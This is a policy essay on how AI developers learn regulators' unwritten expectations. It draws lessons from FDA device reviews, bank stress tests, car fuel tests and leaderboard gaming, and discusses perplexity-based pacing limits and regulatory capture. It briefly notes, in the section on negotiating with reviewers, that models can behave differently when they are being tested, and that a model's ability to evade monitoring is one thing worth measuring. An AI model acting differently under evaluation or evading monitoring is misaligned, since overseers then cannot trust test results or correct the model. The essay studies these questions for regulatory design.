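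The result applies best to deciding where regulators should look. An AI Office with a small staff would probably achieve more by focusing on the models that worry it most than by giving every provider equal attention. California has no routine inspections under SB 53, and it could learn more if it introduced some and let officials choose the targets.

The Gujarat experiment provides much weaker support for unwritten safety requirements. Inspectors chose which plants to visit, but written emission limits applied to all of them. The experiment did not test what happens when officials also set the limit company by company. Inspectors could also measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with the limit. Nobody has an equally good measure of a model's willingness to deceive its developer, so officials who rely on their impressions may direct their scrutiny badly and take longer to notice.

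Gujarat's regulator had to choose among hundreds of plants, but the EU can question every provider of the most advanced models because there are only a handful. The harder choice is which model, capability or safeguard to examine, and past inspections offer little help with a danger that has not appeared before. OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack from Hugging Face, so a regulator choosing by reputation might not have examined those agents either.

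A regulator could still choose a few of its evaluations at random. With so few developers, it would need years to learn from the results whether officials' own choices were better than random ones. But a developer with a good reputation could no longer count on avoiding evaluation.

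## How developers work out what a regulator will accept

Even a detailed written standard leaves questions that only officials can settle, and officials usually answer them for one company at a time. A developer therefore has to combine what officials tell it with what it can learn from competitors, former officials, lawyers, speeches and the press.

### Asking the regulator

Direct feedback is the most useful source because it concerns the developer's own model. In *Regulatory Conversations*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2002) used the title's term for all communication among the people involved in a regulatory system, including this kind of feedback, and argued that these exchanges are part of regulation itself. People use them to settle what words mean, coordinate what they do and contest each other's decisions.

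Shared language matters because a newcomer can misread a regulator's warning. When the FDA uses the phrase "a review issue", which Parrillo's interviewees described, an experienced company understands that its study may not count, but a newcomer might think the agency is inviting it to discuss the study's design. A company can argue about what a word means, but the official has more power because they decide whether the product goes on sale.

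Officials sometimes have no precise answer. *Providing Value to New Health Technology* quotes a medical device regulator who said "we don't have anywhere written" how many patients a trial needs for a particular type of device. The official guessed that for some technologies, colleagues "know by experience". A company can learn that number only by proposing a trial and seeing how reviewers react, and reviewers with different experience may react differently.

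Developers may also learn late what a regulator will accept. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, describes Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts. In 2002 the company believed it was close to FDA approval, but the agency recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. Regulatory consultants told Stern that they often advise companies to start working with the FDA very early, so that the companies can help the agency develop its evaluation standards before they apply.

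A company that asks early also reveals its plans early, and an official may object to something that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, considered this kind of relationship in British finance, where the regulator was trying to shift from detailed rules toward broad principles. Principles are supposed to let firms choose how to comply, but firms that don't know what enforcers will accept may behave very conservatively, and so may the regulator's own staff. Black thought the approach could build trust between the two sides, but would work only if they already trusted each other to some extent. Black and a co-author later observed in *Encouraging regulatory conversations* that regulators and firms both prefer "the comfortable certainties of checklists".

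An official's answer may no longer hold once that official leaves the job. *Regulatory Interpretation* (2010) compares the conversational view with one drawn from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought interpreting a rule means finding the purpose and principles that best justify it. A developer that knows why a reviewer asked for a safeguard can make a better case to the next reviewer than one that only remembers the request.

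### Competitors and former officials

A developer can watch what happens to its competitors, but it usually sees only the result. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, other companies could see how long it had waited, but not the "many changes" it had made. Published no-action letters reveal more because they describe each firm's plan.

Stern found a hint in the votes of the FDA's outside advisers that a competitor's approval can be valuable. At 110 meetings over seven years, advisers with recent financial ties to industry were 18% more likely than others to vote for a new medical device. Surprisingly, the difference came from advisers voting for products that competed with those of the companies they had ties to. Stern suggests, on preliminary evidence, that they may have been "paving the way", since later devices get through review faster once the FDA has approved the first. Stern also offers a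 simpler explanation, that people who are optimistic about medical technology are more likely both to take industry money and to vote yes.

Companies also swap advice. *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, quotes the chief executive of a start-up who still didn't know which class of medical device to choose. Other start-ups had recommended avoiding heavily regulated routes as much as possible. Avoiding them may save a small company money, but no one learns what the regulator would have accepted.

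Former officials can explain how reviewers reach a decision, which of their questions matter and who has the final say. US law permanently bars former federal employees from representing a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, but it generally lets them advise the company behind the scenes. Stern cites research finding that, among device companies backed by venture capital, familiarity with regulatory procedure predicted success better than technical knowledge did. Chinese filing agents sell similar experience.

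Knowledge of how a regulator works can go out of date quickly. Someone who left the US government's AI testing centre in the spring of 2026 would have known how its staff ran a test, but not how they worked after they began reporting informally to the White House that autumn.

### Client notes, speeches and leaks

Law firms send clients their interpretation of a new legal text within days and post it online. After President Trump signed the executive order on pre-release review in June 2026, Ropes & Gray warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model would cross the classified threshold. It also warned that voluntary frameworks tend to become "de facto standards of care" when many companies join them.

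In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggested that developers start assessing their models' cyber capabilities, consider which staff would need security clearances, and allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules. They noted that the order set no penalty for staying out, but thought that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. If most developers follow such advice, officials may come to expect these steps from everyone, although the order does not require them.

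Client notes explain a text better than they predict what officials will do. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated June 3, correctly stated that the order gave the government no power to stop a public launch. Nine days later, the Commerce Department used a different power to restrict Anthropic's models.

Crowell & Moring made the common mistake of placing the 30 days of government access before public release rather than before release to trusted partners. Law firms also have an interest in making new rules sound demanding, and the note by Levi and colleagues carries a notice that some states consider it advertising.

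Speeches and testimony show what officials care about, but rarely what they will accept. In July, Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that companies now knew what tools his bureau had. Developers could tell from this that the bureau might use export controls again, but not which models would lead it to do so.

Leaks can be more specific, as with the "Mythos level" standard. But both accounts of that standard reached the public through Axios and may have come from the same person. An anonymous source also chooses what to reveal, and a developer reading the story can't ask follow-up questions.

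### How many attempts it takes

Suppose a regulator scores each model for safety and keeps the pass mark secret. A developer knows only that the mark lies somewhere in a 10-point range, and each submission returns only pass or fail. Its fastest method is to submit a version that scores in the middle of the range. If this version passes, the mark is in the lower half, and if it fails, the mark is in the upper half. The developer then tries the middle of the remaining half, and so on. After n submissions, the width of the remaining range in points is

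10 / 2ⁿ

The remaining uncertainty about the mark is 0.16 points after six submissions and 0.08 after seven. To find the mark to within 0.1 point, the developer needs seven submissions, or 210 days at 30 days each. A developer that already knows the mark to within one point, perhaps from a conversation with a former official, needs only four submissions, or 120 days, saving 90 days.

A developer can use competitors' results in place of some of its own submissions if it knows their models' scores as well as whether they passed. Three well-placed results would narrow the range from 10 points to 1.25. A list of approved models without scores would help much less. An explanation from the regulator would help most, because a developer learns more from hearing that its model fell about two points short than from hearing only that it failed.

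Few companies would search this way. A developer whose first submission passed would launch the model rather than submit a weaker one to see whether that passed too, so it would learn only that the pass mark was no higher than its score. The search also fails if the regulator moves the mark. If the mark rose by 0.1 points a month, it would rise by 0.7 points during the seven months the developer spent trying to find it to within 0.1.

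### How far above the mark to aim

A developer with only one chance to satisfy a regulator before its launch date has to choose a safety margin. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, modelled how firms respond when they don't know exactly where a legal standard lies. They found two opposing effects. Firms have less reason to be careful if they might escape punishment even when they are careless. But a little more care also reduces the chance of being punished, so it may save a firm the whole penalty. Firms may therefore take more or less care than is best for society, depending on which effect is stronger.

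The model is easiest to follow with a fixed penalty. Let k be the cost of raising a model's safety score by one point and L the cost of a rejection. The developer thinks the mark follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around some average. One more point of safety reduces the chance of rejection by roughly the height of the curve at the developer's current score, which statisticians call the density, f(a). The developer should keep adding safety until the next point costs as much as it saves:

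k = L × f(a)

Here a is the score at which the developer should stop. Suppose each point costs $1 million, a rejection costs $20 million, and the developer's model already scores at the average expected mark. The best margin then depends on how widely the possible marks are spread, as measured by their standard deviation.

| Standard deviation (points) | Best aim above the average (points) | Remaining chance of rejection |
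|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 5% |
| 4.8 | 4.8 | 16% |
| 7 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Above about 8 | No extra effort | 50% |

At first, more uncertainty makes the developer more careful, which fits Black's account of conservative firms. Once the standard deviation passes about 4.8, the best margin shrinks, because the possible marks are so spread out that one more point seldom changes the outcome. Above about 8, adding another point is never worth it. A regulator that keeps its criteria vague to encourage caution could therefore make developers less careful.

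A developer that starts well below the average may give up sooner. If the standard deviation is 7 and its model starts 10 points below the average, the developer would have to spend $13.6 million to reach the best aim in the table, but this would cut its expected rejection costs by only $12.4 million.

The cost of rejection, L, matters just as much. If the developer could fix and resubmit its model for $2 million in total, extra effort would no longer be worthwhile once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.8 points. Submitting early and waiting for the reaction would then make more sense than building in a large margin. A long delay while competitors advance would make L much larger and justify more caution.

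Regulators can change how careful firms are by adjusting the penalty as well as by clarifying the standard. Calfee and Craswell show that a fixed fine should equal the added harm from a slightly riskier choice divided by the resulting increase in the chance of a fine. The traditional advice was to divide the total harm by the total chance of punishment. With a fixed fine, this works when a person has only two options, such as whether to commit murder, but not generally when a firm can choose among many levels of safety.

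The model leaves out several things that matter to AI developers. It assumes that firms care only about average costs, but a start-up that could not survive one rejection would aim higher. Calfee and Craswell confirm that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to do too much, at least where violators pay for the full harm. The fixed penalty also treats a narrow miss like a wide one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) argues that regulators with limited resources may go after the worst violations, and if so, a small margin, or none, may be enough. Finally, the firm in the model cannot ask questions, resubmit or persuade the regulator to move the mark, all of which developers try to do.

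### What published guidelines did for medical devices

Ariel Dora Stern's study of medical devices provides some of the best evidence on how unclear expectations burden companies. High-risk devices such as pacemakers need FDA approval before sale, and the FDA groups similar devices under a product code. Stern compared approval times for 847 devices by the order in which companies entered each group.

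The first device in a new group spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the first competitor to apply after its approval. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the published version of the study, estimates that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Applying even later shortened review little further, so almost all of the extra time fell on the pioneer. Earlier research had found that pioneer drugs, by contrast, get through review slightly faster than later ones. Drug companies know much better than device companies what to submit, since drug trials usually follow the same three phases, while device trials vary a great deal.

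Stern concludes that delays for the first heart device in a new FDA product code came mainly from uncertainty about what an application should contain and how to judge it. The FDA sometimes opens a new code for a variation on a familiar device, such as an implanted defibrillator with a second electrode. This let Stern separate the effect of a new code from the extra time reviewers might need to understand a new technology. The first product in a new code took five to seven months longer, even after Stern allowed for whether the FDA had already approved the same kind of technology. Being the first to use a kind of technology made no clear further difference.

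The result on technology is less certain than the result on product codes. Stern sorted the heart devices into only eight kinds of technology, so the test included very few devices that were the first to use their kind of technology, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of several months.

Stern then looked at how approval times changed when the FDA published guidelines for nine product codes of heart devices. Companies first submitted drug-coated stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, in 2002. The FDA published its criteria for them in 2008, after approving four. Average approval time for these stents fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. Stern also matched devices covered by guidelines with similar heart devices that had none, and estimated that guidelines cut approval times by 6.1 months, or 41%.

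That is a large effect, but only 15 of the devices came after the guidelines. The FDA also chose which products to write guidelines for, and it may have chosen those it would have reviewed faster anyway because its staff had gained experience. Matching can correct only for differences that Stern could measure. The study measured speed, so it doesn't show whether the FDA's decisions became better or worse.

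The findings still add to the case for publishing the procedural parts of an AI review, such as which tests to report and in what format. The FDA took six years to do this for stents, a period that would span many generations of AI models, so officials would have to publish much sooner. Guidelines written that early would rest on less experience and probably need frequent revision.

Delays for pioneers may also affect who goes first. Small private companies made up 7% to 17% of the pioneers in heart devices and 14% to 23% of the followers, depending on Stern's definition. The difference was only weakly significant, but it fits the idea that companies with less money prefer to let another company familiarize the regulator with a new kind of device.

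### When companies' own practices become the standard

Companies had designed and tested several stents, and the FDA had reviewed them, before the agency wrote its stent guidelines. Early applicants can influence later requirements this way even if they never ask for a particular rule. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger described a broader version of this process in *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999). "Endogeneity" here means that the organizations a law regulates help determine what it requires.

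Edelman and colleagues studied the grievance procedure, which lets employees complain about discrimination inside the company. US civil rights law banned discrimination in general terms and did not require employers to set up such procedures, but personnel specialists promoted them as protection against lawsuits, and many employers adopted them. Courts then began to treat the procedures as evidence that an employer was behaving fairly. In 1998, the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help available. Edelman and colleagues call the specialists' early advice a "rational myth". The specialists promised a legal benefit that courts had not yet clearly granted, and their advice became more accurate as more employers followed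 it.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their own frameworks for managing severe risks from frontier models in 2023, when no law required them to. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 later made such frameworks central to what developers are expected to do. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreak severity could also become a regulatory expectation if officials start using it to decide when to intervene.

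The parallel is inexact because legislators and the code's drafters adopted the frameworks deliberately and consulted people outside the industry, while courts accepted grievance procedures case by case. Companies' involvement is also useful in practice because they know which safeguards they can build. But a judge can more easily confirm that a grievance procedure exists than determine whether it protects anyone, and an official reading a safety framework has the same difficulty. A new developer that copies the leading companies' frameworks can learn a lot about what passes, but it may also copy their weaknesses.

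## Meeting the test without meeting its purpose

Officials who cannot measure safety directly have to measure something related to it, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. A developer can pass by making its model safer or by changing only what officials measure, for example by blocking keywords to pass a Chinese filing review. If raising the test score by one point costs $1 million through real safety improvements but $200,000 through tuning the model to the test (both figures are invented), a developer that only wants to pass will choose the tuning.

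Repeating a test makes it easier to pass without meeting its purpose, because developers learn more each round about what officials measure. A measure that tracked safety well before developers aimed at it may then stop doing so. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, quote the economist Jón Danielsson: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes."

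Officials often keep their criteria secret to prevent gaming, which is one reason to classify the US benchmarks for cyber capabilities. Secrecy is less effective than it seems if developers can resubmit, because they can locate a hidden pass mark from a few results. It also has a drawback that economists have studied most carefully in bank regulation.

### What secrecy does to a cautious bank

Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much the largest US banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. This stress test helps determine how much capital, or loss-absorbing funding from shareholders, each bank must have. Until 2018, the Federal Reserve described its loss models only in broad terms. Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, defended this in 2016, warning that full disclosure would lead banks to "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test".

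In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) worked out when that argument holds. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, but the regulator has only an imperfect estimate. The bank wants the risky asset even when it is bad for society. If the bank buys it and the regulator's estimate is too low, the bank fails the test, has to switch to the safe asset and suffers a loss, such as a fall in its share price.

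If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys every risky asset that will pass, including those it knows to be dangerous. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to weigh its chances. Let q be the chance that the asset passes, u the bank's profit if it does, and c the cost of failing. The bank buys when

q × u > (1 − q) × c

Suppose that a good asset and a bad one would each earn a bank $7 million if they passed the regulator's test. The regulator's model is imperfect, so it passes the good asset 70% of the time and the bad one 30% of the time. A bank that would lose $5 million by failing buys only the good asset, which is what the regulator wants. A bank that would lose $20 million buys neither, so secrecy has made it too cautious. If the regulator makes the test easier, so that the good asset passes 90% of the time and the bad one 60%, the second bank buys the good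 asset, but the first bank now buys the bad one as well.

| Secret test | Bank that loses $5 million by failing | Bank that loses $20 million by failing |
|---|---|---|
| Original pass mark | Buys only the good asset | Buys neither |
| Easier pass mark | Buys both | Buys only the good asset |

With one bank, or several similar ones, the regulator can find a pass mark that works. Leitner and Williams prove that full secrecy always beats full disclosure in that case. If banks differ a lot and must all face the same mark, full disclosure is better. They also find a use for partial disclosure, in which the regulator tells the bank only whether its estimate is above a cutoff. A low result discourages the bank from buying, while a high one may encourage it to take too much risk. Partial disclosure works best when the test is hard and the banks have a strong appetite for risk.

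AI developers probably differ at least as much as banks do. A large company can survive a three-month delay that would bankrupt a start-up, so a secret test strict enough to restrain the large company may stop the start-up from submitting a good AI model. The comparison has limits because the bank in the model decides only once, while real firms can learn from earlier results, and secrecy protects the test less each time they do.

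### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

Starting in 2019, the Federal Reserve released more detail, including worked examples on hypothetical loans, but banks still complained that they could fail unexpectedly even after careful preparation. In December 2024 it announced plans to revise the test, and trade groups representing the largest banks sued the Federal Reserve the same month. The Federal Reserve (2025) then proposed to publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, as well as the alternatives that staff had considered.

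The Federal Reserve Board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for public comment every year on the hypothetical recessions used in its stress tests and on major changes to the models. From 2028, it will average each bank's two most recent results.

Banking groups argued that openness would make the test more accurate and help banks plan. The economist Paul Kupiec had made a stronger case for disclosure in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*. He used data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources, and pointed out that outsiders cannot check the accuracy of a model they cannot see. Secrecy therefore hides the regulator's mistakes as well as its pass mark, and a bank that discovers a mistake by experience has good reason to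 keep quiet about it.

Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and leave banks less resilient, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wanted the agency to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Every large bank passed in 2026, and the banks then paid shareholders a record amount. That could mean the banks were strong or the test had become too easy.

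The Federal Reserve expected the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. That forecast doesn't settle the dispute about gaming, because the same amount of capital will cover more risk if banks move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. Banks may also all move into the same assets, and Leitner and Williams warn that even the earlier worked examples could have this effect.

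Averaging is easier to defend, because the Federal Reserve could have reduced the harm from surprises this way while keeping its models secret. If one year's result unexpectedly rose by two percentage points, the bank's requirement would rise by one point for two years instead of two points for one year.

### Fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road

European regulators measured fuel consumption in a laboratory, on a fixed, published cycle of speeds that carmakers had decades to study. The rules let manufacturers make many choices that lowered the result, such as starting with a fully charged battery, and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured.

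*From Laboratory to Road* (2018), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, compared official fuel consumption figures with records from more than a million cars. On average, cars used about 8% more fuel than their official figures in 2001 and 39% more in 2017. Air conditioning and fast driving explain part of the gap, but drivers' habits are unlikely to have changed enough to make it grow about fivefold. Carmakers had meanwhile gained a stronger incentive to achieve low official figures, because the EU had introduced binding limits on average emissions and several countries taxed cars by their official figures.

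The EU began replacing the test in September 2017 with a longer and more realistic one. The ICCT later found that the gap under the new test was about 8% for cars registered in Germany in 2018, but had grown to 14% by 2022. The 2018 figure may make the new test look better than it was, because the EU planned to base carmakers' later targets on the emissions they declared, which at first gave them a reason to declare high ones. Even so, the new test clearly reduced the gap, which then began to grow again.

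New cars in the EU now also carry meters that record how much fuel they use on the road. The first data showed that plug-in hybrids' carbon dioxide emissions were about three and a half times the official figures, mainly because drivers charged the cars much less often than assumed in the test. Keeping the laboratory cycle secret would not have revealed this gap.

### Many attempts and one published score

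AI developers have found a simpler way to improve a score, which is to test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena, people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena had let a few developers test many versions privately and withdraw all but the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

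Picking the best-scoring of several versions raises a score even if all the versions are equally good, because every score depends partly on luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies' scores differed by 17 points. If luck gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equal versions will score about 20 points above its true level on average, and the best of two about 6 points above. Singh and several colleagues worked at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

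More votes after release will gradually reduce the effect of luck on a model's score, but they won't correct for a version built to please voters. Meta's high-ranking entry was a special version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, and the version the public could download ranked much lower. LMArena tightened its policies afterward. In response to Singh and colleagues, it also agreed to change how it selected models for comparison, but it refused to publish scores for unreleased versions because the public could not test them. Private testing therefore remained in place, and a developer that can test 27 versions still has an advantage over one that can test two.

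A regulator could remove most of this advantage by requiring developers to register each version before testing it and to report every result, so that every attempt is counted. Alternatively, it could retest the chosen version with new questions and ignore the earlier scores.

### Gaming a negotiation

Officials who negotiate over each model depend heavily on what the developer shows them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance.

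That is a legitimate reason, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding bad news. But a company with bad news could use the same right and give the same reason. METR had protected itself by securing the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. An official who only meets with a company's staff may never learn what they left out.

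Developers can also use timing to their advantage. A developer can submit an early version, before the final training that makes it more capable, and later argue that the changes were minor. It can also submit the finished model two weeks before an announced launch, when any objection from officials will disrupt customers' plans and attract complaints. Banks face a similar temptation to sell risky assets just before a reporting date and buy them back afterwards.

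A developer can also fix only what the reviewer noticed. If it receives a list of 20 prompts that produced dangerous answers, it can train its model to refuse those 20 and little else. The reviewer can guard against this by disclosing ten and withholding the other ten. If the revised model refuses all the disclosed prompts but still answers most of the withheld ones, the fix was too narrow. Models can behave differently when they are being tested, so a good result may mislead officials even if the developer has acted honestly.

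### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026, developers argued in public about a test that nobody had yet adopted. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits of this kind, as reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

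Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of documents. Developers take the probability that the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next, average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the "loss", and calculate

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain perplexity. Developers would then want their models to look worse than they are, which is usually much easier than making them look better.

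*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something that occurs in text. An auditor would catch that at once, but a milder version might be harder to spot. If a developer made its model a million times less likely to predict some unimportant 1% of the text, the loss would rise by 0.14 (1% of the natural logarithm of a million) and perplexity by about 15%, while the model would be almost as useful as before.

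Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One was that developers could game it by changing their training methods to raise the loss at almost no cost, without weakening the model, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes the argument.

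Loss also fails to measure what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scored on Anthropic's version of a broad index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
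| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. This leads to Kaplan's third objection, that developers held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely than pretraining to make models depart from what people intend.

Kaplan works for a competitor, and a limit on pretraining would affect the two companies differently. But the figures support the objection, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity leaves out progress after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still favour a limit if a reasonable third party supervises it, because people would probably notice blatant gaming and could then amend the standard. Their argument depends on the supervisor, whose auditors would have to read training code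 and data, and perhaps train the model further to recover abilities a developer had hidden. Even then, the auditors might disagree about whether an unusual training method was an attempt to cheat or a new idea.

Besides loss, Kaplan would measure a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to distort all of these at once. Casper and colleagues make a similar case for setting separate thresholds for the money and the computing power spent on a model. A developer can save computing power by paying people to write training data, or save money by having machines generate it, but it can't easily stay below both thresholds.

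A threshold can also fail when no developer is gaming it. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that, so some of the most capable models may fall outside the definition because training has become more efficient. Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds every three or six months.

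### Public aims and hidden questions

Regulators can tell developers which dangers they will test for, how they will score the results and what happens after a failure, while keeping the individual questions secret. A start-up would then know what to prepare for, and no developer could pass by memorizing answers.

Hidden questions work best when officials draw them at random from a large pool. A developer whose model is safe in nine areas out of ten would pass every time if officials published a list of questions that left out the tenth. If they chose 20 questions at random from all ten areas, the developer would escape detection only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Leitner and Williams cite an exception from the economist Edward Lazear. When inspectors can check very little and penalties barely influence people, announcing the checks in advance may work better, because people will at least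 behave well where they know they will be checked.

Officials also need to replace questions after using them, since developers learn something about the test from each result. They can publish the old questions, which would let outsiders check whether the test had measured the right things and would answer much of Kupiec's objection to secrecy. Some questions should carry over from one round to the next, so that officials can tell whether a new set is harder.

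New questions will not help if the test measures the wrong thing, as the plug-in hybrids showed. To detect that problem, officials need evidence from ordinary use, such as incident reports and random checks of the version customers get. With this evidence, they can correct a poor test of everyday refusals fairly quickly. It is much less useful for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the first clear evidence that the test had failed might be an attack.

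## Capture and unequal treatment

Regulatory capture occurs when officials come to serve the firms they oversee. It differs from gaming a test, which developers can do even when officials are trying hard to stop them. Capture is easy to allege, because critics can describe almost any decision a company likes as a favor to it. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a New Rambler review of a book edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, reports their complaint that most people who allege capture make no rigorous effort to prove it.

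Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count an outcome as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and results from the industry's influence. An honest mistake that happens to help a company isn't capture, and neither is lobbying that fails or advice that improves a rule. Harm to the public interest is hard to judge in AI regulation because people disagree about what that interest requires. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues heard 14 different goals for AI regulation.

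### Four routes

Companies lobby officials and legislators and donate to election campaigns. They also supply technical facts that officials can't get elsewhere. A company can benefit by choosing which facts to supply, even if it never lies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast-changing industries are especially prone to capture when a few companies hold most of the knowledge and resources.

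Staff move between regulators and companies. An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it, and one who came from the company may still sympathize with it. Officials who work closely with an industry may also gradually adopt its views, even if no one offers them anything.

| Route | What private dealing adds | How it affects published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Opponents can't answer an argument they never hear | Companies also lobby the people who write laws |
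| Dependence on expertise | No outsider can correct a slanted account | Drafters rely on companies too, but critics can comment on the draft |
| Movement of staff | Former officials know preferences that nobody wrote down | Former drafters know what an ambiguous clause was meant to do |
| Adopting the industry's outlook | Officials hear few other views | Drafters may share the same assumptions |

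Private dealing probably increases the risk of capture most when officials rely on developers for expertise. If a developer tells an official that a safeguard would take a year to build, a competitor that built one in two months could dispute the estimate in a public comment round, but not in a meeting it doesn't know about. Private dealing adds least to the influence of campaign money, which can affect a statute as easily as an informal expectation.

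Groups other than developers could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, health-care businesses and media companies, among others. These groups could press a regulator to block useful products. Private talks between officials and developers largely exclude them, which makes this kind of capture less likely but capture by developers more likely.

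### Two examiners, one bank

Banks can choose their regulators to some extent, so a lenient regulator may attract different banks. For example, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a new regulator in 2007 after its existing ones had become more critical. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying state-chartered banks, many of which federal and state examiners took turns examining after a 1994 law, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both groups used the CAMELS rating scale, and the schedule did not depend on how the bank was doing. If one group consistently gave the same banks worse ratings, the difference had to come from the examiners.

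Federal and state examiners rated banks on the same written scale, but federal examiners were much tougher. From 1996 to 2010, they made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. At banks that the Federal Reserve shared with the states, the split was 73% to 27%. State examiners also made 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The average gap between federal and state ratings was about a third of a standard deviation of a single bank's rating over time. It was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

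Banks seem to have learned what to expect from each group of examiners. Some began to adjust their reported expenses, profits and bad loans in the two quarters before federal examiners were due. During the federal examiners' turns, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

Leniency may have done harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed and where banks had repaid less of the government's rescue money from the 2008 crisis. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation wider was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" (rated 4 or 5). That result is weaker evidence than it appears because a tough federal examiner helps produce the rating that defines a problem bank. Bank failures aren't defined by ratings, but states differ in many ways, and Agarwal and colleagues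 caution against reading the pattern as proof of cause.

Of the explanations tested for why state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, concern for the local economy was the strongest. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider. The gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners. Measures of corruption in state government explained almost none of it.

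Agarwal and colleagues had written in an earlier draft (2012) that capture could explain some of the differences between states, so this conclusion depended partly on the analysis they chose. One later result is still consistent with capture. The gap was about 30% wider for banks one standard deviation larger, and large banks pay state agencies higher fees. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so concern for jobs or a lack of skill would explain the result equally well.

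Officials who want their country to lead in AI could go easy on its leading developer for much the same reason that state examiners went easy on banks when unemployment was high. Nobody would have to lobby them, and the public would still bear the extra risk.

### Officials who leave for the industry

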